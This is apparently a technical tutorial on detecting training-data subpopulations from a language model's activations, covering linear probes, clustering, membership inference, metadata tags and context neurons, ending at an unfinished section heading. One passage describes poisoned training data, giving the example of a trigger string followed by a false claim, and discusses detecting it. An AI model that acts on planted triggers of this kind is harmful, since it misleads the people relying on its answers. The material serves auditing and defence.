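# Detecting distinct training-data subpopulations from a model's internal representations

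## What is being detected, and what one needs to detect it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It learns to do this by training on a very large mixture of writing, including web pages, books, program code, court filings, forum threads, and sometimes material that its developer never meant to include. The mixture is too large for anyone to read in full. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Detecting training-data subpopulations means using the finished model to identify groups of text in that mixture. A subpopulation is any group of training examples with a common origin or character. The evidence comes from the model's activations,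 the numbers it computes inside its layers while it processes an input.

Suppose an auditor has an open-weight model, meaning that the developer has published its parameters for download, but the developer has not published the training data. The auditor also has five groups of documents: European Union legislation, film subtitles, forum posts, Victorian novels, and an exam that researchers use to test models. The auditor wants to know which of these groups the model learned from, and in roughly what proportions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this property inference, which means learning a fact about a training set as a whole, such as the share of it with some attribute, by interacting with the model.

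Anyone with the model's parameters can run any document through it and record the activations, but interpreting them correctly is harder. When a model processes a statute as a statute, the activations may look much the same whether it learned from that statute or only from similar ones.

### Groups that overlap

A text's source is where it came from, such as a website, publisher, archive or dataset. Close reading can suggest the source, but establishing it requires a record of the text's origin.

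A register is a kind of language suited to a situation. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) gives news, reviews and song lyrics as typical registers. One source can contain many of them. In the paper's data, a single collection of English web text included about 695 billion tokens from wikis and information sites, 314 billion from discussion forums, and 20 billion from lyrics and poems. A document could have several register labels or none.

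Era is the period in which someone wrote the text, and dialect is the form of the language that a particular region or community uses. Both differ from register. According to *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025), the features of a register serve the situation, while style is the habit of one person, or of a group of people at one time. A court judgment from the 1880s differs in register from a novel of the same decade, but has more or less the same register as a court judgment from last year.

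"Domain" is the least settled of these words. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, cite a common definition that ties it to a corpus from a specific source, but object that "medical text" can mean research papers or conversations between doctors and patients. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, use it for any partition of a dataset, and partition web pages by topic and again by format. The two partitions were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (each label determines the other). Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, would drop hard categories and treat texts as points in a "variety space", whose dimensions include dialect, topic, genre and the writer's age. A domain is then a region of that space,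 with some members more typical than others.

The line "Viruses and virus-like organisms" comes from a corpus of European Union law, so its source is legislation, but its topic is biology. Its register is that of an official document, its era is recent and its dialect is standard written English. When Aharoni and Goldberg clustered sentences by their activations, the line was grouped with the medical texts. That is an error if the goal is to detect source, but hard to fault if the goal is to detect topic. An auditor needs to decide which of the two to look for before judging whether the method worked.

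People disagree about such labels as well. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to sort text into 11 genres. The majority choice matched the recorded source for 68% of single sentences and 81% of five-sentence passages. All the annotators who saw "Is that all that's left?", a line of fiction, labeled it conversation. Some of a detector's apparent mistakes will therefore be due to doubtful labels, especially on short texts.

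### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, a vector being an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at "organisms" can come to carry something about "viruses". The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector and do not replace it, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, explain. For one token, the vector after layer ℓ is

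h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and call its value at a given layer and token the hidden state. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how, after the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities for the next token.

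Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 1,000-token document produces about 131 million numbers in the residual stream, counting one vector per token per layer. An auditor who wants to compare whole documents has to reduce this, usually by choosing one layer and then one vector. The last token's vector is a natural candidate, because each position in these models has access only to its own token and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the entire input. The alternative is to pool the vectors of all the tokens into one, usually by averaging them, but this discards detail. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the average over a French passage cannot show whether the model was responding to French in general or only to French nouns.

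### Comparing documents

Once each document is a single vector, the auditor can compare groups of documents. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the method. For example, three pages of legislation might have the vectors (3, 1), (5, 2) and (7, 6), and three pages of subtitles (1, 3), (3, 4) and (5, 8). Neither entry separates the groups on its own, because their ranges overlap in both. Subtracting the second entry from the first does separate them, giving 2, 3 and 1 for legislation and −2, −1 and −3 for subtitles.

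That subtraction defines a direction in the space of vectors, and a linear probe is a simple classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples in order to predict a label from activations. It multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Here the weights are 1 and −1 and the threshold is 0. A cruder method finds the same direction by drawing a line between the average vectors, or centroids, of the two groups, which are (5, 3) for the legislation and (3, 5) for the subtitles. Both methods classify a new document at (6, 5) as legislation, because its sum of 1 is above the threshold and it lies nearer the legislation centroid.

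Clustering does not use labels. A program receives the six vectors and the number of groups to find. One common method, k-means, looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the vectors and their own group's centroid. Splitting the vectors into legislation and subtitles gives a total of 44. Putting (7, 6) and (5, 8), perhaps the two longest documents, in one group and the other four vectors in the second gives 17, so the program picks this grouping instead. A probe can still easily find the difference between legislation and subtitles in the vectors, but clustering misses it because it follows the largest difference, which here is a different one.

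A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason if its contrasting examples are poorly chosen. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians whose negative examples are random tokens. Few of those tokens concern people, so the probe cannot distinguish "politician" from "person". An auditor who contrasts legislation only with subtitles may likewise build a detector of formal prose. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method for this sort of reason. A working probe shows that the label can be predicted from the activations, but not whether the model uses that information or where it came from.

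Some methods use gradients instead of activations. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next: about 0.7 if the model gave it 50%, and about 3 if it gave it 5%. The loss gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved slightly. If raising a parameter by 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.002, its entry is −2. Each training step computes the gradient on a batch of examples, then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Activations describe how the model processes a document with its parameters fixed, while the gradient describes how those parameters would change if training continued on that document. The gradient is also far larger, with 405 billion entries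 per document for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Four questions about one page

The auditor can ask four questions about the page of legislation that contains the line about viruses, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

A reader can tell what kind of text a passage is from its vocabulary and layout, without knowing anything about the model. So can a text-only baseline, which is a classifier given the text but no access to the model. If a probe on the activations labels a passage as legislation, the auditor learns that the model's internals separate legislation from other writing. The label doesn't show that the model was trained on that passage, since a law passed after training ended would very likely get the same label.

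*Was it in the training data?* The page's wording is the same whether or not the developer collected it, so the wording can't show whether the model was trained on it. A date on the page can at most rule it out. The auditor needs a training trace, meaning information in the activations, or in some other measurement of the model, that is there because the model was trained on this page and that nobody could read from the text alone. Deciding whether a given text was in the training data is called membership inference, and a text that was is called a member. Many tests start from the model's loss on the text, which training tends to lower for members.

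*Which training examples caused this behaviour?* Suppose the model answers a question about plant import rules incorrectly, in phrases close to those on the page. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to that answer. One method, the influence function, uses gradients to estimate how the behaviour would change if one example counted for more or less in training. The page may have contributed almost nothing even if it was in the training data, because the model learned the same phrases from a hundred other copies.

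A training example is poisoned if somebody put it into the data to give the model a behaviour its developer does not want. For example, the auditor's copy might have an odd string of characters in the footer, followed by a false statement about which plants are safe. The document is still legislation, or a forgery of it, and it may have been in the training set and shaped the model's answers, but none of this makes it poisoned without that intention. A detector cannot observe a person's intention, so it can look only for side effects, such as an unusual reaction to the string.

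The questions also require different levels of access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or certain activations. White-box access covers the weights, activations and gradients, and "outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. An open-weight release, for example, gives the auditor full access to the model but often none to the data it was trained on.

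| Question | What a test usually needs | What the training corpus would add |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of text is this? | The text; activations, to see whether the model separates the kinds too | Little |
| Was it in the training data? | The text and the model's output probabilities, activations or gradients | A direct search for the text |
| Which training examples caused this behaviour? | Candidate examples, with gradients or activations for each | The full set of candidates |
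| Did someone plant it? | The suspect text and the model's activations or outputs on it | The chance to compare it with every other training example |

An auditor without the corpus is short of labels as well as candidates. Any documents that someone has sorted into legislation and other text can be used to train a probe to recognise legislation, but training a probe to recognise members requires known members and non-members that match them in kind and date. A developer who keeps the corpus private has usually kept the list of members private too.

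### Scoring a detector

Most of these methods give each document a score, and the auditor flags those that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose three documents from the target group score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four others score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three target documents, a true-positive rate of 67%, and one of the four others, a false-positive rate of 25%.

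The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a random target scores above a random non-target. The seven documents form twelve target/non-target pairs, and the target scores higher in ten of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

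A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless when the targets are rare. If a corpus of a million documents contains 100 planted ones, a detector that catches all 100 at a false-positive rate of 1% also flags about 10,000 ordinary documents, so about 99% of the documents it flags are false positives. For planted text, the relevant measure is the share of targets caught at a very low false-positive rate.

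## Why a model trained on mixed text learns to tell its sources apart

Text in ordinary pretraining isn't labeled by source, but identifying the source helps a model predict the next token, because the same words continue differently in different sources. After "The parties", a contract is likely to continue with "agree", and a novel with "lasted until dawn".

### The best prediction over a mixture

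Suppose a text comes from one of several sources, and write s for a source. By the ordinary rules of probability, the best possible prediction is

P(next token | text so far) = Σₛ P(s | text so far) × P(next token | s, text so far).

The predictor averages the continuations expected from each source, weighted by the probability that the text so far came from that source. Each weight starts at the source's share of the training data, which is its prior probability. Each new token then multiplies the odds on a source by a likelihood ratio, which is the token's probability if the text came from that source divided by its probability if it didn't.

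If legislation makes up a tenth of the mixture, the odds that a page is legislation start at 1 to 9. If its first token is four times as likely in legislation as elsewhere, the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. A second token of the same strength raises them to 16 to 9, or 0.64. After five such tokens, the odds are 1,024 to 9 and the probability is about 0.99, although no single token was strong evidence.

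Now suppose the next word is "shall" 20% of the time in legislation and 5% of the time elsewhere. A predictor that ignores the source always gives "shall" the same blended probability, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065. A predictor that uses the five tokens gives it 0.199. When "shall" does come next, the loss falls from 2.73 to 1.62. When another word comes next, the second predictor does slightly worse, but over many pages of legislation its average loss on predictions of this kind is about 0.10 lower. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours parameters that produce this reduction.

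Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, show that the argument holds for any kind of network. The average loss is lowest only when the model's predictions match the true probabilities at every position in the text, so a model that reaches this minimum has to adjust to the source as it reads. They checked this on small transformers trained on coin flips. Each sequence came from one coin, drawn from a set of coins with different biases, and was not labeled with the coin it came from. The models' loss closely followed the curve the formula predicts. For a fair coin, the loss rose at first, as expected, because the first few flips of any coin make a biased one look likelier.

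Some sources are much quicker to tell apart than others. In another of their experiments, half the sequences mentioned a Mr. Dursley and half a Mr. Wonka, and one occurrence of the name was enough to identify the source. If two sources use the same words and differ only in how often they use them, the evidence builds up slowly. Riechers and colleagues describe a natural order for narrowing down the source of real text, from language to genre to author to attitude.

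The prior is the only number in the calculation that does not depend on the document's text. If legislation made up half of the training data instead of a tenth, the probability that the document is legislation would be 0.94 instead of 0.64 after two tokens, and 0.999 instead of 0.99 after five. A model's estimate of the source can therefore reflect the make-up of its training data, but mostly near the start of a document.

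### What the formula leaves open

A model gains only from distinctions that improve its predictions, so the groups it learns can differ from the ones people name. If two archives hold the same kind of court judgment, telling them apart does not help the model predict the text. It might instead separate the preambles of laws from their annexes, even if nobody specified that division.

The formula also gives the right probabilities without specifying how a network should compute them. A linear probe works only if the information lies along a direction in the activations, and good prediction does not require that. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, point to a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves one of their prediction tasks perfectly but does not linearly represent the hidden state behind the text. Only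 experiments can show whether trained models represent it linearly.

### Belief states in the residual stream

Most of these experiments use artificial text from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random among a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. Anyone who knows the machine can calculate the probability of each hidden state after each token. Researchers call these probabilities the belief state. They play the same role as the weights on sources in the formula, except that the hidden state can change with each token, while a document's source usually stays fixed.

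Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on text from a machine with three states and three tokens. The correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the final layer's 64-number activation vectors reproduced the fractal closely. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the texts, the same procedure put every point near the centre. With a second machine, no single layer contained the belief states, but all the layers joined together did, so an auditor who reads only one layer can miss a distinction the model makes.

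Those machines had only three to five states, and each model was trained on a single process instead of a mixture. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) adds a second process that interacts with the first. Linear probes recovered each process's belief state separately, with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. This is encouraging for detecting two properties of a document at once, such as its register and its era.

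In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved from toy networks to six open-weight language models to study in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its parameters. They credit Xie and colleagues (2022) with treating this as inference over a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which the model works out which process is generating the text. Balcells and colleagues argue that the model must also track the state that process is in. They gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 different machines. Once predictions had settled, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Overwriting that part of the activations with an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse, so the models were using the information.

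Balcells and colleagues designed three of the four families of machines for the study, so the models are very unlikely to have trained on those machines' output. The models' activations still tracked the hidden structure. A model can follow the source of a text closely without having trained on that source, so a successful probe is poor evidence that the source was in the training data.

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary prose. A teacher model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations, at each token, along one of eight directions. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. They were arranged in a ring, and the active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average before switching to one of its two neighbours. A small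 transformer learned from these documents alone, with no labels. A linear probe on its activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the teacher.

Two control models help show how much of this came from the training data. One was trained on text with the same eight directions but with random jumps between them, and a probe on it scored 52% on the same documents. The other was trained on unsteered text, and a probe on it still beat chance. Most of what the original probe picked up was therefore also available to models trained on different text.

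Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction, using only the part of each document before the first switch so that the passages contained no transitions to learn from. Of the 2,520 possible arrangements of eight points on a ring, the true order fitted the first model's averages best, but it ranked around the middle in both controls. In this case the activations did contain a trace of training, but finding it required control models and a planted pattern that Jerpelea already knew.

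### Useful facts among junk

A difference between sources can also affect how much a model learns from each. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of invented people. They estimated a model's capacity as the bits of fact it stored per parameter. When the training data contained only useful biographies and training presented each fact 100 times, models stored about one bit per parameter.

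They then made useful biographies one eighth of the training tokens. The other seven eighths were junk biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them. Finally, they repeated the experiment with a special token at the start of every useful biography. The table gives the loss of capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no junk.

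| Exposures to each useful fact | Loss with junk, no tag | Loss with junk, useful text tagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | None |
| 600 | 1.5-fold | – |
| 1,000 | 1.3-fold | – |

The two runs with 100 exposures contained the same amount of useful text, so the junk did not simply displace it. Useful and junk biographies also followed the same sentence templates, so only the names could distinguish them unless a tag marked the source in the first token. The kind of junk mattered too, since capacity for the useful facts did not fall when the junk seven eighths consisted of variations on the lives of just 1,000 people.

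Allen-Zhu and Li compare their tag to a domain name such as wikipedia.org and conclude that models can learn on their own which domains are rich in knowledge. The experiment supports this conclusion for one perfectly reliable tag. It measured what the models had stored but didn't test whether their activations separated the two kinds of biography.

### Source tags on real web pages

Later work put real domain names and other metadata in front of web pages during pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), a domain name such as en.wikipedia.org worked about as well as the full web address, but its ending alone, such as "org", did clearly worse. Short topic labels written by a model, such as "Technology leader biography", were about as useful as domain names. As one possible explanation, the paper tentatively suggests that the metadata lets the model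 prioritize useful sources, in effect adjusting its own training mixture.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the test performance of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and labels for topic and format did not noticeably speed up training.

Differences in how detailed the labels were may explain the disagreement. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, compared coarse and fine versions of the same metadata on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A quality score rounded to 3, 4 or 5 did not help, but with a two-digit score, or with web addresses, the model matched the 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens. Open-ended topic and format labels also helped, whereas a fixed scheme with 576 combinations did not. Average accuracy over nine tests rose modestly, from 46.7%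 to 47.7% with web addresses and to 47.3% with either the two-digit score or the open-ended labels.

The benefit may not come entirely from knowing the source. The end of a web address often summarises the page, so a model can lower its training loss by copying words from it. To avoid this problem, Fan and colleagues ran a further test in which they put the same five blank tokens in front of almost every text. These tokens carried no information about the document, yet average accuracy still rose, to 47.1%. The model had also learned to distinguish quality without being given labels, since the pattern of the model's attention to the blank tokens differed between documents of low, medium and high quality, though not clearly between topics or formats.

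### Learning which source to rely on

A source can be useful because its statements agree with the rest of the data. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model picks up on this agreement. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned (further trained) an existing model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

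In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag, a random string that stands for a source. Separate documents contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with those answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. The second stage introduced new aliases through definitions alone, all of them correct, so the tag was the only clue to reliability. A third of these definitions carried the reliable tag, a third the unreliable one, and a third a tag that was new to the model.

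Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times and call the difference small but significant. The difference was larger when they asked the model directly whom an alias stood for. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so someone looking only at the loss would have missed the difference in what the model learned from them.

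The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters. It nearly vanished when each training step used the whole dataset, although performance in general also fell. On the direct questions, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. Definitions with a brand-new tag also did better on those questions than those with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, which does not fit well with a simple explanation based on trust. They used only artificial datasets and had no conclusive explanation of the mechanism.

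### When the tag is missing

An auditor usually has pages without tags. On such text, a linear probe may fail to identify the source of what a model learned, even if the model learned more from one source than from another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this after the first stage of training. They took the activations on questions about an alias, with no tag in the question, and trained a linear probe to predict which tag had accompanied the alias in its definition. In the standard setup, the probe did no better than guessing, even though the model treated the two tags differently.

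The probe did succeed when the definitions put the alias before the tag, probably because the model then had to predict the tag from the alias and so had to store the connection. In the standard order, the tag came first and the model never had to recover it. A failed linear probe doesn't rule out that the information exists in some other form. Learning can also differ by tag without a stored label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradient on a definition aligned more closely with the gradient on the matching questions when the definition had the reliable tag. A training step on such a definition would then improve the answers more, whether or not the model later retained the tag.

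Training with source tags can make the source harder to read from a model's representations of untagged text. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial text from 32 grammars, each defined by five binary choices. They trained some models with three or all five of those choices given as tags before half the texts, and one model with no tags. They then tested linear probes on every model using untagged text. After five tokens, probes on the models trained with tags were near chance at identifying the grammar, while probes on the model trained without tags did notably better. The gap had largely closed after 50 to 100 tokens.

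The text the models generated followed the same pattern. Given five tokens to continue, the model trained without tags produced a grammatical text 81% of the time, compared with 7% for the model trained with three tags and 0% for the model trained with five. Given 25 tokens, all of them exceeded 80%. In terms of the formula, a tag supplies the weights on the sources, so a model trained on text that often includes tags gets less training in inferring those weights from the words.

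All these models nevertheless predicted the next token equally well on average, with a loss of about 0.887 after five tokens. Higuchi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off, in which the tagged models are worse at inferring the grammar but better at continuing the text once they have inferred it. Models with the same loss can differ greatly in how well a probe can read the source, so an auditor cannot infer probe accuracy from loss.

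On real web text, tags seem to help. Fan and colleagues trained probes to identify a document's topic, its quality and, for newspaper articles, which of 13 journalists wrote it. They removed the metadata before testing. Probes on the model with ordinary pretraining had the lowest accuracy on all three tasks, and training with web addresses improved accuracy for authorship and quality. This need not contradict the grammar experiment, because the probes used up to 100 tokens of each document, and by that length the gap between Higuchi and colleagues' models had mostly disappeared. The probes were small neural networks, not linear classifiers, so the result does not show that a single direction encodes the source. Every model read the same documents, so the differences between them must come from how they were trained.

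## Testing for a group you can name: source, register, era or dialect

When the auditor can name a group and collect examples of it, the natural test is a linear probe. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the texts, because a probe learns whatever best separates its examples, which may not be the labeled property.

### Choosing the texts

Film subtitles are a poor contrast for legislation, as explained earlier. If most of the collected laws concern plant health, research papers and news reports on the same subject are better, because the probe can then distinguish the laws by little other than how they are written.

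The texts should also match in length. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that activations vary in a growing number of independent directions as a document goes on, so a probe might only be separating long documents from short ones. Cutting every text to the same number of tokens prevents this.

Parallel text, in which the same content appears in every group, gives the closest match. *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?* (Sallouh, Popovič and Färber, 2026) uses a corpus of travel sentences that exist in 25 Arabic dialects and in the standard language. Parallel text works for dialect but is rarely practical for source, because sources as different as statutes and novels seldom share the same content.

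Fixed openings can also reveal which group a text belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues took random stretches from the middle of parliamentary proceedings so that the opening would not reveal the speaker's country. They also skipped the first 50 tokens of program files, which often contain a licence notice. An auditor should likewise remove the standard header from each law, or the probe may detect only the header.

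*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) shows how a probe's label can be confounded with another property. The probes were meant to recognise three kinds of reasoning, but the examples of each kind came from a different dataset. The first check trains a second probe to predict the dataset. If it does as well as the original probe, the original result cannot distinguish reasoning from dataset. Another check predicts the activations from format alone (the dataset, the number of answer options and the length), subtracts that prediction and probes the remainder. If accuracy drops to chance, format explains the whole result. An auditor can subtract the effects of length, markup and line breaks in the same way.

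### Choosing a layer and a position

The best layer is hard to guess, so researchers usually fit a probe at every layer and compare the results. Sallouh and colleagues' probes were least accurate in the middle layers of two multilingual models. They also measured clustering in a model trained mostly on Arabic, where dialects stayed distinct until the later layers and then merged. The auditor should choose the layer on one set of documents and report accuracy on another, because the highest accuracy among 32 layers is partly due to luck.

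For a question about a whole prompt, the last token is a reasonable place to read. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses it because it comes just before the model starts to answer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also reads the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, either at one layer or with all layers joined. Joining the layers takes more computation, but it guards against missing part of the answer when no single layer holds all of it, as Shai and colleagues found in their work.

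Almost every token carries a little evidence about the kind of document it comes from, so it makes sense to average the model's representations over tokens, though not necessarily over all of them. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which tests whether an answer is faithful to a passage, averages over the answer's tokens only. Faithful and unfaithful answers share the same passage and question, so including those tokens could only dilute the difference.

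### What averaging gains

Suppose that tokens from legislation score an average of 0.2 standard deviations higher along the probe's direction than tokens from other writing. A threshold halfway between the two averages is 0.1 standard deviations from each. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the probe classifies a single token correctly 54% of the time.

Averaging 100 independent tokens leaves the gap between the groups unchanged but divides the random spread by 10, the square root of 100. The gap is now 2 standard deviations, so each group's mean lies 1 standard deviation from the threshold. Accuracy rises to 84%, although the probe is no more accurate on single tokens than before.

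Real tokens are not independent. A passage about fisheries stays about fisheries, so if one token's score is too high for reasons unrelated to legislation, its neighbours' scores probably are too, and averaging does not cancel the error. If every pair of tokens has correlation ρ, the variance of an average over n tokens is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n,

where σ² is the variance for one token. With n = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, this is 0.109σ² instead of 0.01σ². The gap is then about 0.61 standard deviations and accuracy is 62%. The 100 tokens are worth about nine independent ones, and 1,000 tokens would still give only 62%.

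The formula is a simplification, since correlation in real text varies with distance, but strong dependence between tokens is well documented. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. So 50 short extracts from different laws are usually a better sample of legislation in general than one long law.

### Fitting and testing the probe

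A vector of 4,096 numbers gives a linear probe a great deal of freedom. With 1,000 documents, it can almost always find weights that separate the training examples perfectly, even if somebody assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Regularisation limits this freedom. The usual method adds a penalty to the probe's training loss:

average classification loss + α × (sum of the squared weights).

A larger α keeps the weights smaller. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* tunes α on a development set separate from the final test.

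Some researchers also compress the vectors first with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* keeps 16 of 2,048 directions, so the probe has to fit only 16 weights and a threshold. It computes the scaling and the compression from the training documents alone, because including the test documents would leak information about them.

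Compression can discard the direction the auditor wants. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examines whether text favours the near or the distant future. In one of its datasets, the leading components did not show this distinction, but a probe trained with labels recovered it almost perfectly. The earlier clustering example failed for the same reason.

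A small neural network can score higher than a linear probe, but the result is harder to interpret. *Grounding Probes* points out that a multilayer probe can compute the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence of what the model had already computed.

The test documents must be new to the probe, so the data should be split by document. A split by token can put tokens from one document on both sides. Holding out whole sub-sources is a stronger test. For example, the auditor could train the probe on European Union regulations about farming and fisheries, then test it on EU directives about banking or on national laws. A probe that works only on the farming and fisheries regulations may have learned their vocabulary. If it works on all the EU documents but fails on national laws, it has learned one institution's drafting habits, which may be what the auditor wants if the question concerns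 source.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measures how much a probe's performance drops when the register changes. It trains a probe to recognise correct medical answers written in textbook style, then tests it on new facts in several registers. The gap is the AUC on textbook prose minus the AUC on the other register, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.80 would have a gap of 0.15. In a similar test, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* found that a probe trained on texts that only implied a time span did about as well on texts that stated one.

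### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe can find a direction that has no effect on the model's output. Two kinds of intervention test for this. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation vector, ablation removes that direction from the vector:

h′ = h − (h · u)u.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction u to the hidden state h, giving h′ = h + αu, and the auditor checks whether the output changes as expected. Ablating a legislation direction should raise the loss on laws much more than on novels. If it raises both equally, the intervention has probably just damaged the model.

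The layer where a probe works best may be the wrong one to steer. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, probe accuracy peaked at layer 26, but steering had the most effect at layers 19 to 22. One plausible reason is that fewer layers remain to process a change made later. An auditor who steers only at the probe's best layer could wrongly conclude that the distinction doesn't affect the model's output.

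A successful intervention shows only that the model uses the distinction when it processes text, not which documents it learned the distinction from.

### Source: patents, French and Go

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues applied probing, already a standard technique, to the sources of a training corpus. They used seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, a public corpus assembled from named sources. One task was to identify the source of each of 8,413 passages, each 512 tokens long, drawn from nine sources, including GitHub, Wikipedia, court opinions, the Enron emails and US patent filings. Other tasks covered nine European languages and nine programming languages.

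They probed neurons instead of the residual stream. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a layer's feed-forward part, just after the step that transforms each number separately. Because of that step, a single neuron is more likely to have a meaning of its own than a single entry of the residual stream. They averaged each neuron's value over the passage and fitted sparse probes, which may use at most k neurons, lowering k from 256 to 1. A probe with k = 1 tests whether one neuron is enough to detect the group.

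A single neuron was very nearly enough to identify some groups. The researchers found neurons that were active on French, on code in the Go programming language, and on documents from the US patent office. They called these context neurons and suggested that one of their functions is to resolve ambiguous tokens. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go. The researchers also recorded the neurons' activity on every token, which addressed the concern that an average over French text might reflect only French nouns.

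Ablation gave the clearest evidence that the models used these neurons. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has 12,000 neurons, setting the French neuron to zero raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has 524,000 neurons, the same procedure with one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the researchers' suggestion that larger models sometimes divide one broad feature among several more specialized neurons. An auditor who ablates a single neuron in a large model should therefore expect little effect, even if the model relies on the distinction.

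The neurons also didn't respond to exactly the text their labels described. The French neuron fired on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons stopped firing inside comments. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers and did very well on the probe's dataset. But on a wider sample, titles accounted for less than half of its activity, and most of the rest came from section headings. The probe's negative examples were random tokens, and too few of them were headings to reveal the mistake. A source detector needs the same check on a large, ordinary sample of text before anyone relies on it.

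The passages for the source task came from the Pile's test set, so the patent neuron responded to patents in general, including ones the model wasn't trained on. All seven models were trained on the same data, so the study couldn't compare them with a model trained without patents. The study is good evidence that Pythia recognises patents and uses that recognition, but it can't show whether a similar neuron would appear in a model trained on few of them.

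### Source in mixture-of-experts models

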